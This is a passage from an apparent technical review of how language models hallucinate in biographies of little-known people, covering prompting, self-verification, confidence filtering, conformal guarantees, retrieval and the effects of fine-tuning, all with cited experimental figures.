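When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, without any change to the weights, no model setting chose the wrong scientist more than 3.4% of the time. A user who has no such profile may still raise precision by rewording the request, having the model check its own draft, or generating several drafts and dropping the claims that are inconsistent across them. But precision also rises when a biography gets shorter, so the number of claims matters as much as the precision score.

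### Asking for brevity, caution or a refusal

Asking for a shorter biography is the easiest way to reduce errors. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, 94.5% of GPT-4o's claims were correct at 100 words and 90.5% at 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the shorter version contains 88% fewer errors, mostly because it makes fewer claims, and it also contains 79% fewer correct claims.

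Models also follow length requests only loosely. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026), Xiao, Wang and colleagues asked three small open models for biographies of the 183 people from the 2023 study, at set lengths between 100 and 400 words. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B missed the requested length by 55 words on average and came within ten words of it in only 8.6% of cases. When the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence to insert a running word count, the average miss fell to nine words. A language model rated the biographies for coherence and factual accuracy, and the combined rating hardly changed (3.12 without the counter, 3.14 with it). Anyone comparing prompts should therefore count the claims a model made rather than rely on the requested length.

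A prompt can also be used to encourage caution. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B to "Include only facts you are confident are correct" and not to pad the text with guesses. They also asked for one fact per sentence and provided a six-sentence biography of Albert Einstein as an example. They generated 20 biographies for each of 682 people and used GPT-5.4 to compare them with the people's Wikipedia articles.

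Only about 40% of the biographies were free of false claims. This measure is strict, because one false claim fails the whole biography. If every biography had ten claims and errors were independent, 91% precision would be enough to produce that figure. But the labelling rule was lenient. It counted a line as false only if the article contradicted part of it, whereas FActScore also counts claims that the article doesn't support.

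Every biography in the experiment came from the same prompt, so the 40% does not show what effect the request for confident facts had. Measuring that effect would require running the plain request, "Tell me a bio of", on the same model and people, and comparing precision and claim count. Although the prompt was cautious, it may also have encouraged guessing about obscure people, because it described the name to come as a "well-known entity". Jung and Gonen's questions about invented subjects suggest that a false premise in a prompt can have this effect. The prompt allowed brief biographies but never mentioned declining to write one.

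The effect of telling models they may decline to answer varies widely. With identical wording in Robertson and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.1 declined 36.9% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 2.0%, so the difference must come from the models. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday despite a similar instruction. Such an instruction can help only if the model has an internal signal that separates what it has learned from what it has not. The signals that Ferrando and colleagues found respond to the subject's name rather than to individual facts.

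### Having the model check its own draft

A model sometimes gets a fact wrong in a long text but right when asked about that fact alone. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which ChatGPT was asked to list politicians born in New York and included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When asked separately where each was born, it correctly answered Chicago and Boston.

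Their method, Chain-of-Verification, exploits this difference in four steps:

1. The model drafts a response.
2. Given the draft, it generates questions that test the claims. For a sentence that dates a war to 1846–1848, the question might be when the war started and ended.
3. It answers the questions, without a search engine or any other outside help.
4. It revises the draft in light of the answers.

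The third step has several versions. In the "joint" version, the model writes the questions and answers together with the draft in view, which makes it likely to repeat the draft's mistakes. The "two-step" version answers the questions in a new prompt that omits the draft. The "factored" version also omits the draft but gives each question its own prompt, so the answers cannot influence one another. "Factor and revise" adds a prompt for each question that compares its answer with the draft. With 12 questions, "factor and revise" takes 27 calls to the model instead of one.

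The researchers tested the method on Llama 65B, an open model from early 2023 that had not been trained to follow instructions. The clearest results come from 56 requests for lists of people, such as politicians born in Boston, because they counted correct and wrong names separately.

| Llama 65B, names per list | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
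| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

The two-step version doubled precision entirely by deleting names. It removed 77% of the wrong names and 36% of the correct ones, leaving about one name per list. On a harder set of lists taken from Wikipedia categories, the factored version raised precision from 12% to 22%, while the average number of correct names fell only from 0.55 to 0.52. On factual questions with several answers, it raised precision from 40% to 50% and the share of correct answers found from 38% to 46%, so the checks there must also have recovered some answers that the draft had missed.

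Dhuliawala and colleagues report fewer hallucinations in biographies, which they requested with "Tell me a bio of" and checked with Min and colleagues' combined Inst-LLaMA checker. A second-hand online summary, systems-analysis.ru's *Chain of Verification*, gives a FActScore of about 71.4 for the factor-and-revise version. Without a claim count, it is unclear whether the model corrected its errors or deleted them, though the list results suggest that much of the improvement came from deletion.

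The method depends on the weights containing the right answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this problem for engineering, where a model without outside data may confirm its own mistakes. Little-known people present a similar difficulty, although the checks can still reveal guesses. If someone's birthday wasn't in the training data, the model will probably give one date in the draft and another in reply to the check question, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai. The conflict shows that the model is guessing, but the model has no basis for choosing between the dates, so the revision improves the biography only if it leaves the birthday out. Errors about famous people may be harder to catch, because a strong association, such as Obama with Chicago, can produce the same wrong answer both times.

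Hiding the draft from the model while it answers the check questions may matter less for newer models. Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced this step because models tended to repeat hallucinations already in the text. When Zhao and colleagues planted errors in the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies, the rest of the text was as accurate as before. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiment tested how the model continued a text rather than how it answered check questions.

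### Scoring claims and dropping the doubtful ones

Instead of asking a model to revise its text, a program can give each claim a confidence score and delete those with low scores. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, compared three ways of computing the score:

- **Agreement.** The model writes four more biographies of the same person, and the score is the share of them that support the claim. A claim that three of the four support scores 0.75.
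- **True or false.** The model receives the claim and the question whether it is true. The score is the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false".
- **Stated confidence.** The model rates its confidence from 1 to 5, and the program averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Liu and Wu had found single numerical ratings unreliable.

Checking for agreement between drafts works because guesses vary, while facts the model has learned well tend to recur. Like self-checking, it can miss false associations, because they can recur too.

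Researchers have also tried to compute confidence from word probabilities. *HalluEntity* (2025) tested this on individual names, dates and similar details in biographies, which GPT-4o had labelled using lists of checked facts. The simplest score, the likelihood of the words, had an AUROC of 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3 8B, barely better than chance. The best of the five scores, Focus, reached 0.78. Both figures were the same with the much larger Llama 3 70B. Plain likelihood is a poor guide partly because the probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as facts. When a sentence could truthfully continue in several ways, each may have a low probability.

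Even at an AUROC of 0.78, filtering out most false details also removes many true ones. If the scores of true and false details follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that removes 80% of the false details also removes about 40% of the true ones. At an AUROC of 0.57, removing the same share of false details removes about 72% of the true ones.

The same filter has very different results for famous and obscure people. The table shows the better filter applied to two 30-claim biographies, assuming the precision human annotators found for ChatGPT in the highest and lowest popularity bands.

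| | Best-known people | Least-known people |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims before filtering | 24.0 | 4.8 |
| Unsupported claims before filtering | 6.0 | 25.2 |
| Precision before filtering | 80% | 16% |
| Supported claims after filtering | 14.4 | 2.9 |
| Unsupported claims after filtering | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Precision after filtering | 92% | 36% |

The filter more than doubles precision for the obscure person, but most of the remaining claims are false. This calculation assumes that errors are equally easy to detect in both groups. Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that errors about obscure subjects are easier to detect, so a real filter might achieve precision above 36%, though it would still have fewer than five supported claims to keep.

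### What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a filter's threshold. The user sets a tolerated failure rate $\alpha$, and the method guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every claim left in a new biography is correct. This guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are inaccurate.

The procedure starts with a calibration set, a number of biographies whose claims already have true or false labels. For each one, the program finds the highest score of any false claim. Keeping only claims above that score would have made the biography entirely correct. With $n$ calibration biographies, the program sorts these values from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

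$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose the highest-scoring false claims in nine calibration biographies score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95, and the user tolerates failure in 20% of cases. Then $k$ is 8 and the threshold is the eighth score, 0.80. If the new person comes from the same population as the nine, the highest score of a false claim in the new biography is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions among these scores. In eight of the ten, it is no higher than 0.80 and the filter removes every false claim.

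The invented biography of Marta Elvik shows what such a threshold can cost. The scores here are also invented.

| Claim | Correct? | Score | Kept at 0.80? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist. | Yes | 0.95 | Yes |
| She was Norwegian. | Yes | 0.90 | Yes |
| She taught in Bergen. | Yes | 0.70 | No |
| She won the Lindqvist Medal. | No | 0.60 | No |
| She was born in 1931. | No | 0.40 | No |

Precision rises from 60% to 100%, but the reader no longer learns where Elvik taught. Real filters can remove much more. In one of Liu and Wu's examples, the standard method with a target of 90% reduced Llama 2's biography of the actor Henry Cavill to a single claim, that he was born in Jersey in the Channel Islands.

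The promise concerns the average over the whole population. Suppose that nine in ten people in the calibration set are well known, and that a false claim survives in 15% of their filtered biographies but in 65% of those of obscure people. The overall failure rate is

$$0.9\times 15\%+0.1\times 65\%=20\%$$

The 80% guarantee holds exactly on average, but a reader who looks up an obscure person gets an error-free biography only 35% of the time. If the user applies the threshold to a group of people more obscure than the calibration set, the 80% average no longer holds.

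Liu and Wu tested how large such gaps are in practice. They took 8,541 people named in the short answers to a collection of real Google search questions or in the Wikipedia articles that accompany the questions. Two small models from 2023, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, wrote the biographies. Liu and Wu estimated fame by counting the kinds of facts that Wikidata records about each person, and put people with fewer than 25 in the lowest group.

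They first examined calibration, or whether a score can be read as a probability. Scores are calibrated if 80% of the claims that score 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other value. The raw scores were far from calibrated. The table gives the typical gap between the score and the actual share of correct claims, computed as the square root of the published average squared error.

| Typical gap in percentage points | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
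|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 57 | 55 |
| True or false | 34 | 25 |
| Stated confidence | 13 | 47 |

A standard correction fits a curve from the scores to the observed share of correct claims. For Llama 2's agreement scores, it reduced the gap between the two from 57 points to 1.5. But the gap was still 24 points for people from Europe and the Middle East in the group with the fewest Wikidata entries. When Liu and Wu added each person's group memberships to the correction, that gap fell to 8 points. For both models and two kinds of correction, the five groups that gained most from this change all consisted of people with few Wikidata entries.

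The conformal guarantee held up better. The standard method in the worked example above missed its 90% target by only two to four points in the groups where its errors changed most, and the misses had no clear relation to fame. A second method, which predicts a separate threshold for each biography from its scores, did worse on obscure people. In the lowest Wikidata group, it missed the target by 5.6 points for Llama 2 and 6.6 for Mistral. Adding group information reduced these errors to 1.7 and 1.2. Liu and Wu report the size of the misses but not their direction, so the biographies could have been less reliable than promised, or the filter could have been stricter than necessary.

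The guarantee nearly holds even for people about whom models make many errors, partly because the filter can delete everything about an obscure person, and an empty biography counts as a success because it contains no false claims. In another of Liu and Wu's examples, the standard methods left nothing of the biography of Merritt Butrick, an actor known for his roles in *Star Trek*. The versions with group information kept, among other things, that he was an American actor.

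Group information also requires a lot of labelled data. On the 683 people from the FActScore study, with about 546 biographies for calibration, it did not improve the conformal results, probably because each group was too small. The labels came from an automatic checker based on Llama 2 7B, so the method guarantees only that the checker would accept every remaining claim. If the checker accepts false claims about little-known people, as the 2023 program did, the true failure rate is higher than $\alpha$.

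### Choosing a whole biography instead of cutting one

Deleting sentences can leave a text that is disjointed or too thin to be useful. To avoid this, Emmenegger and colleagues choose among complete drafts. Llama 3.3 70B writes 20 biographies of each person, GPT-4o rates its confidence in every claim, and a program multiplies the ratings within each biography. A draft passes if the product reaches a calibrated threshold. The program then picks at random from a pool of the passing drafts and a standard refusal.

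Multiplication makes the test demanding for long texts. Ten claims rated 0.98 give a product of 0.82, while 30 such claims give 0.55, so the method favours shorter drafts even when each claim is equally credible. It also favours refusals when few drafts pass. The refusal has a fixed weight of 0.1, and the 20 drafts share the remaining 0.9. If $m$ of them pass, the probability of a refusal is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\,m/20}$$

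This is 10% when all 20 pass, 69% when only one does, and 100% when none does.

Both this method and the deletion of single claims met their targets, and the claims that remained were about equally accurate. Deletion shortened all the biographies, while the new method refused the hard cases and left the others at nearly full length. When the new method did write a biography under a strict target, the text contained substantially more claims than the version cut by deletion, and GPT-5.4 rated it as more complete and helpful. With refusals included, however, GPT-5.4 preferred the heavily cut biographies. Human readers who would act on a false claim might well prefer the refusal.

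Emmenegger and colleagues did not split the results by popularity, but their explanation applies to obscure people. Choosing among drafts can produce a better biography only if Llama has written a good one. If all 20 are wrong, refusing is the only way to meet the target. The ratings also depend on more than how Llama is prompted, since GPT-4o is a larger model and may have learned facts that Llama has not.

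### Supplying documents

Retrieval adds information that the weights lack, so it should help most with the people a model has learned least about. If a model could copy from documents with 90% precision for any subject, it would gain 10 points over the 80% ChatGPT scored in 2023 for the best-known people, and 74 points over the 16% it scored for the least known.

Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *KARLA*, supplied facts from YAGO, a database of 109 million facts taken largely from Wikidata. They tested several methods with the small open Qwen3 models:

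- **Facts in the prompt.** A program finds the person in YAGO, turns every fact listed there into a short phrase such as "Giuseppe Tornatore was born in: Bagheria", and places the phrases before the request.
- **Lookups by instruction.** The prompt describes the kinds of facts in the database, and the model has to write its own queries.
- **KARLA.** Fine-tuning teaches the model to produce a query at the point in a sentence where a fact is due. A program then pauses the text, looks up the answer and inserts it.

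KARLA changes the model's weights rather than its prompt, but it is a useful comparison for the other two methods. The table shows results for the smallest and largest models on the first 100 people in the FActScore data, with ChatGPT as the checker.

| | FActScore, 0.6B | Claims, 0.6B | FActScore, 8B | Claims, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 22.8 | 40.5 | 26.4 | 39.2 |
| Lookups by instruction | 24.4 | 27.7 | 32.2 | 22.2 |
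| Facts in the prompt | 53.1 | 31.4 | 58.2 | 30.3 |
| KARLA | 53.0 | 40.5 | 57.3 | 39.4 |

Placing the facts in the prompt more than doubled precision at both model sizes. With them, the smallest model was far more accurate than a model 13 times its size writing from memory. Telling the models to look facts up helped much less, because they typically wrote one query and then continued from memory. In Crespin and colleagues' results, KARLA outperforms facts in the prompt on biographies only with the 4B model, one of four sizes, although they state the advantage without that limit. KARLA's more consistent advantage is making about nine more claims per biography at a similar precision.

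Much of KARLA's gain depends on a short description that accompanies each name and tells the model who the person is. A database entry for a birthplace helps little if the model has mistaken a film director for a footballer. Without these descriptions, the 8B model's score fell from 57.3 to 38.7, only slightly above the 35.9 it reached when every lookup failed.

The biography scores are not split by popularity, but another experiment shows how fame affects a model's use of retrieved facts. Crespin and colleagues took 400 subjects, including people and cities, and replaced all the facts about each with those of another subject of the same type, so that Paris might have London's population and area. They then asked questions whose correct answers followed the altered facts. With those facts in the prompt, Qwen3 4B gave the altered answer in 89% of cases for the least popular quarter of subjects,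 93% and 92% for the middle two quarters, and 78% for the most popular. The model was most likely to override the supplied facts where its own associations were strongest. In ordinary use this does less harm than the figures suggest, because what a model has learned about famous people is usually right. For obscure people, the model has learned less that could override the supplied facts, which favours retrieval.

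Even so, the best score in the table is below 60%. When there are few facts on record, a model that keeps writing has to rely on its weights. Suppose the documents support five claims about an obscure person and the model writes 30. If the five are correct and the other 25 have a precision of 16%, the biography contains nine supported claims and scores 30%. Stopping after five would have scored 100%. The Qwen3 models were base models without instruction training and could write up to 256 tokens, so they may have been especially likely to keep writing. KARLA also relies on memory whenever a lookup finds nothing.

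Short questions avoid this problem because each needs only one fact. On 1,399 questions about subjects with fewer than 100 weekly Wikipedia views, Qwen3 8B answered 27% correctly from memory, 59% with the facts in the prompt, and 81% after KARLA's fine-tuning. High accuracy on short questions about obscure subjects therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate biography.

The other weak point is people who share a name. If the search returns the wrong person's page, the model can copy it accurately and still be wrong. If it returns pages about two people, the model may merge them, which is the error D-FActScore was designed to detect. KARLA's search program selects ten candidates for each name, and a small language model uses the context to choose among them. Always taking the first candidate instead changed accuracy on the short questions by only about a point, but the researchers had already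 replaced ambiguous names in those questions with exact Wikipedia titles. They expect the choice to matter much more in real use.

A curated database is also an easier source than the open web, where an obscure person may appear only in passing on a few pages. In the 2023 study, PerplexityAI's precision fell by half from the best-known to the least-known people, even though it searched the web. In WildHallucinations, rarity affected models with search less than models without it, though that comparison was not limited to people.

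### Better claims or fewer claims

Multiplying precision by the number of claims gives the approximate number of supported claims, which distinguishes a more accurate biography from one that is merely shorter. The rows below come from different models and tasks, so only the change within each row is meaningful. The GPT-4o row is calculated from a starting count of 100 claims, on the assumption that the number of claims is proportional to length.

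| Change | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writes 100 words instead of 500 | 90.5 → 18.9 | 9.5 → 1.1 |
| Llama 65B checks its lists (two-step) | 0.59 → 0.38 | 2.95 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B receives instructions to look facts up | 10.4 → 7.1 | 28.9 → 15.1 |
| Qwen3 8B receives facts in the prompt | 10.4 → 17.6 | 28.9 → 12.7 |

Only the last change increased the number of supported claims. The other three raised precision by removing a larger share of the unsupported claims than of the supported ones, and deleting low-scoring claims always works this way. Self-checking and choosing among drafts can also recover a fact that the first draft missed if the weights contain it, as the questions with several answers showed. When the model has learned almost nothing about a person, there is little to recover. Without documents, the most accurate result any of these methods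 can produce is then a very short biography or a refusal.

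## How fine-tuning can raise the rate

Fine-tuning can train a model to write short biographies or refuse by default, but it often raises the hallucination rate instead. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on sample requests paired with good answers. The writers of those answers can look facts up, while the model has only its weights. An accurate sample biography may therefore contain facts the model doesn't know, and training on it can teach the model to invent details.

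### How an accurate example teaches guessing

Suppose the fine-tuning data include a correct biography of Marta Elvik, the invented chemist, and the base model has learned nothing about her. Training adjusts the weights to make each token of the biography more probable, including the year in "was born in 1913", although nothing in the weights yet connects her name with that year.

Fine-tuning could make "1913" more probable in either of two ways. It could store Elvik's birth year in the weights, which usually takes many repetitions and doesn't help with anyone else's biography. Or it could make plausible years more probable after any unfamiliar name, which improves the fit to every such biography in the data at once. After this second change, the model also writes a birth year for the next unfamiliar person.

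Fine-tuning on correct data also makes the model less likely to refuse. The usual training penalty for a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. If the birth years of unfamiliar people are spread evenly over a century, a model that gives each year a probability of 1% has a penalty of 4.6. A model that refuses 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% evenly among those years has a penalty of 9.2.

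Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call the result a "blind guess". If $U$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ the desired answer to example $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ the penalty, the guess is the distribution of answers

$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\in U}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

$P$ does not depend on the question. In ordinary fine-tuning, the minimum is simply the frequency of each answer among the unfamiliar examples.

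Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with short questions. In one multiple-choice experiment, the unfamiliar training questions all had B or C as their answer. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was. In a trivia experiment, the researchers changed the answers to unfamiliar training questions to "I don't know", and the model declined more often as test questions became less familiar. Assigning the same number of "I don't know" answers without regard to familiarity did not have this effect.

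### Training on biographies written with documents

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on biographies. They had the base version of Llama 2 7B write ten biographies of each of 495 people from memory, and ten more with retrieved Wikipedia passages in the prompt. They fine-tuned the model on each set, then applied preference training, which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. They tested the models on biographies of the 183 people from the 2023 study and checked the output with Min and colleagues' combined Inst-LLaMA program. The models wrote from memory except in the second row of the table.

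| Llama 2 7B | FActScore | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with retrieved passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written with retrieval | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preference training, own biographies with higher FActScores preferred | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
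| Preference training, biographies written with retrieval preferred to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Retrieval raised the base model's score by 16 points, but fine-tuning on the biographies written with retrieval produced a slightly worse model than fine-tuning on those written without it. The difference is only 2.2 points, and some of it could be due to chance. Preference training had a much clearer effect. When it favored the biographies written with retrieval, the score fell from 35.7% to 23.5%. The model made about ten more claims per biography than before, but slightly fewer supported ones.

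The preferred biographies probably contained details that the model could not recall, so training rewarded it for supplying such details. A preference for longer answers probably does not explain the increase. On the test subjects, the base model made 34.5 claims with retrieval and 36.4 without, so the preferred biographies were probably no longer than the rejected ones. The two sets may also have differed in style, and the experiment did not separate the effect of style from that of unfamiliar facts.

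Preference training on the model's own biographies, scored for factuality, had the opposite effect and raised the score from 37.9% to 41.6%.

Fine-tuning can raise the hallucination rate by making a model say more, in addition to any effect of unfamiliar facts. Lin and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B as a general assistant on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. The FActScore fell from 53.1% for the base model, prompted with five sample biographies, to 44.7%. Supported claims rose from 15.3 to 21.1 per biography, but unsupported claims rose more, from 13.5 to 26.8. Preference training for helpfulness, which favoured detailed answers, then raised the counts to 24.6 supported and 35.0 unsupported claims and lowered the score to 42.3%.

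The FLAME method replaces the human answers with the base model's own whenever a request calls for facts. With this change, the fine-tuned 70B model scored 49.5% instead of 44.7%. It made about one fewer supported claim and seven fewer unsupported claims per biography.

### A partial replication in 2026

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3 4B and 3,468 Open Assistant examples. They used an automatic checker to test the models on 500 people with Wikipedia pages. The numbers of unsupported claims in the table were calculated from the published precision and numbers of supported claims.

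| Training answers | Refusals | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4 | 36.0% | 5,061 | 9,000 |
| Base model's own (FLAME) | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 | 9,800 |
| Human-written, low-probability claims removed | 3 | 45.1% | 5,043 | 6,100 |
| Human-written, claims the model cannot recall removed | 252 | 56.2% | 2,561 | 2,000 |

FLAME did not help here. Becker and colleagues point out that a base model's own answers can contain false claims, and that training on them may reinforce hallucination. This is probably a bigger problem for a model with 4 billion weights than for one with 70 billion. In Lin and colleagues' pilot study, the 7B model also scored slightly lower after fine-tuning on its own biographies.

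The third row is the strongest evidence that unfamiliar claims in the training data cause errors in biographies. Removing training claims to which the base model gave a low probability cut unsupported claims in the biographies by about a third, with almost no loss of supported claims and no increase in refusals. If the model had only learned to write less, supported claims should have fallen too.

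For the last row, the researchers used their own method, Recall Rewrite. For every factual claim in a training answer, another model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each one twice. The claim stayed if at least two questions had an answer that confirmed it and at most two had an answer that contradicted it. About a fifth of the factual claims failed this test, so even ordinary, human-written training answers contained many facts that the base model could not reliably recall.

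The resulting model declined to write about half the people. Its published FActScore of 76.4% counts every refusal as fully supported, and without the refusals the figure is about 52%. Even that figure reflects an easier mix of people, because the model declined almost only those about whom the model trained on the original answers hallucinated. Becker and colleagues attribute the higher score to a more conservative response policy. They also report reproducing the harmful effect of unfamiliar claims by varying only the share of known claims in otherwise identical training data.

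### Reward models that overrate unfamiliar claims

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Fully fact-checking every answer would be slow and expensive, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score. Kang and colleagues found that a reward model can misjudge answers about unfamiliar people.

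In their biography experiments, each supported claim earned 2 points and each unsupported claim lost 3. This is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a confidence threshold of 60%, so an extra claim raises the expected score only if it is more than 60% likely to be supported. On average, an extra claim gains one point at ChatGPT's 80% precision on the best-known people but loses 2.2 points at its 16% precision on the least known, where accurate scoring would train the model to stop early. But if the reward model counts every supported claim and more than about 52% of unsupported ones as supported, an extra claim about one of the least-known people gains points on average, and training leads the model to add more.

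Kang and colleagues built a reward model on Llama 2 7B and trained it on scored biographies written by GPT-3.5. These biographies contained true details that Llama 2 7B had not learned. The reward model therefore learned to give high scores to details it could not verify, and it greatly overrated biographies of unfamiliar people. The researchers trained a second, "conservative" reward model on Llama 2 7B's own biographies, in which claims about unfamiliar people were mostly false and so received low scores. This model did not overrate biographies of unfamiliar people.

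| Llama 2 7B after | Share of true claims in biographies |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on sample biographies | 47% |
| Reinforcement learning with the standard reward model | 53% |
| Reinforcement learning with the conservative reward model | 64% |

Both versions trained with reinforcement learning made about the same number of true claims, so the conservative reward model helped by reducing false ones. Training with the standard reward model still gave better results than fine-tuning alone, so its misjudgments only reduced the benefit of reinforcement learning. Familiarity may not explain the whole 11-point difference, because the conservative reward model had also learned from text more like the biographies it would later score, which could have made it more accurate in general.

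### Damage to facts the model had already learned

Training on unfamiliar facts can also make a model worse at questions it could previously answer. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues measured this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using Google's PaLM 2-S and short questions based on Wikidata. They asked the base model each question 170 times with different examples in the prompt, and classed the question as unknown if no answer was correct. They then varied the share of unknown questions in the fine-tuning data while keeping the total number of questions constant.

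The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. After five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on separate questions peaked, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at that stage. After 50 passes the model had learned all the examples, and its accuracy was lower when more of them were unknown. When half the examples were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes.

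A linear formula describes the pattern well. If $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set, its accuracy in percent is approximately

$$36.9+7.3k-8.3u$$

When half of the data is unknown ($u=0.5$), learning that half thus lowers performance by about 4.2 points, which matches the observed fall. Performance also fell on questions about kinds of facts absent from the training data.

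In the most extreme case, the model was trained only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on questions that the base model had answered correctly with every prompt was 95.6% when training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes. Changing the unknown answers to "I don't know" kept accuracy from falling with further training, but the model gave fewer correct answers overall. It answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, which is about 36% of all questions, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything.

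Fine-tuning can raise the hallucination rate without reliably adding new knowledge. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model reached up to 80% accuracy on questions similar to its training data but recalled nothing about newly introduced subjects with uncommon names.

With real questions, nobody knows exactly what a model encountered before fine-tuning. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, therefore invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They first trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of them, using 50 rewordings of each biography for half of these people and between 5 and 50 for the other half, who were reserved for testing. They left out the remaining 1,000 people, who stayed unknown to the model.

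The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions about the four kinds of facts. When they replaced the people in the birth-year questions with unknown ones, accuracy on the test people's birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on each of the other kinds of facts fell similarly when they replaced the people in those questions instead. Averaged over the four experiments, accuracy fell by about 1.5 points on the kinds of facts that still had known examples, and by 3.5 points on real questions from Wikidata.

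Even a small number of unknown examples greatly reduced accuracy if the training data contained no known examples of the same kind of fact. Mixing in known examples made the decline more gradual. Moving known examples to the end, so that they made up the last 20% of training, largely restored accuracy.

Dang and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. After training on unknown people, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the surrounding words. This is consistent with blind guessing, where the answer depends on the type of question rather than the person. The errors spread mainly through similar wording. In a set of reasoning tasks, accuracy fell by 16.6 points on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 on questions with the same meaning in different words.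 Biographies often use stock phrases such as "was born in", so they may be especially vulnerable. This is an inference, because the researchers used biographies only to teach the facts and tested the model with questions and reasoning tasks.

### Guessing or interference

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the damage in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), but they dispute the explanation. When half the training questions were unknown to the smallest model, its accuracy on known facts outside the training data fell by about 15 points from its peak. Without unknown questions, it stayed near 96%. Self-distillation, which penalises the model for departing from the outputs of an earlier copy of itself, reduced the drop to about 2 points while the model still learned the new facts.

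Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about subjects that the model represents in a similar way. They trained models on facts about invented places. When the places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", the models forgot facts about existing places, and they forgot more as the number of new facts grew. When the names were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42", the models forgot almost nothing, even with a million new facts. This is evidence against a general habit of guessing as the cause, since that should lead to forgetting with either kind of name.

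This experiment is good evidence about facts the model already had. It is much weaker evidence about obscure people, because Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. If a model never had the facts about someone, fine-tuning cannot make it forget them. Interference could therefore explain new errors about familiar subjects, while learned guessing could explain invented details about unfamiliar ones. The experiment does not rule out guessing even for familiar subjects, because a model might learn to guess after random codes without doing so after ordinary names.

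The 15-point loss came from fine-tuning on data in which half the facts were deliberately chosen to be unknown to the model. With 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak and ended only 2.6 points below the base model's.

### The same example for a famous and an obscure person

A sample answer that gives an obscure person's birthplace, university and first job can be harmful even when every word is true, because the model learns to state that kind of fact without recalling it. A similar answer about a famous person can be harmless, since the model learns to present facts it can already recall. Checking the training data for accuracy does not distinguish the two cases.

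The direct evidence that the fame of the training material matters comes from short questions. Ghosal and colleagues (2024), cited by Gekhman and colleagues, found that models were more factual after fine-tuning on well-known facts than on unpopular ones. In the biography experiments, Lin, Kang and Becker and their colleagues changed the training answers or the scoring. Their results support the idea that training a model to make claims it cannot recall makes it less accurate. But they did not compare training on famous people with training on obscure ones, so their results do not show how much the subject's fame matters.

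Such training can affect biographies of obscure and famous people differently, as an example from Lin and colleagues shows. After standard fine-tuning and preference training for helpfulness, Llama 2 70B wrote a detailed biography of the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew that contained many errors. Its biography of the well-known actor Ji Sung was just as detailed but mostly correct. The version trained with FLAME wrote less about McAndrew but still wrote at length about Ji Sung.

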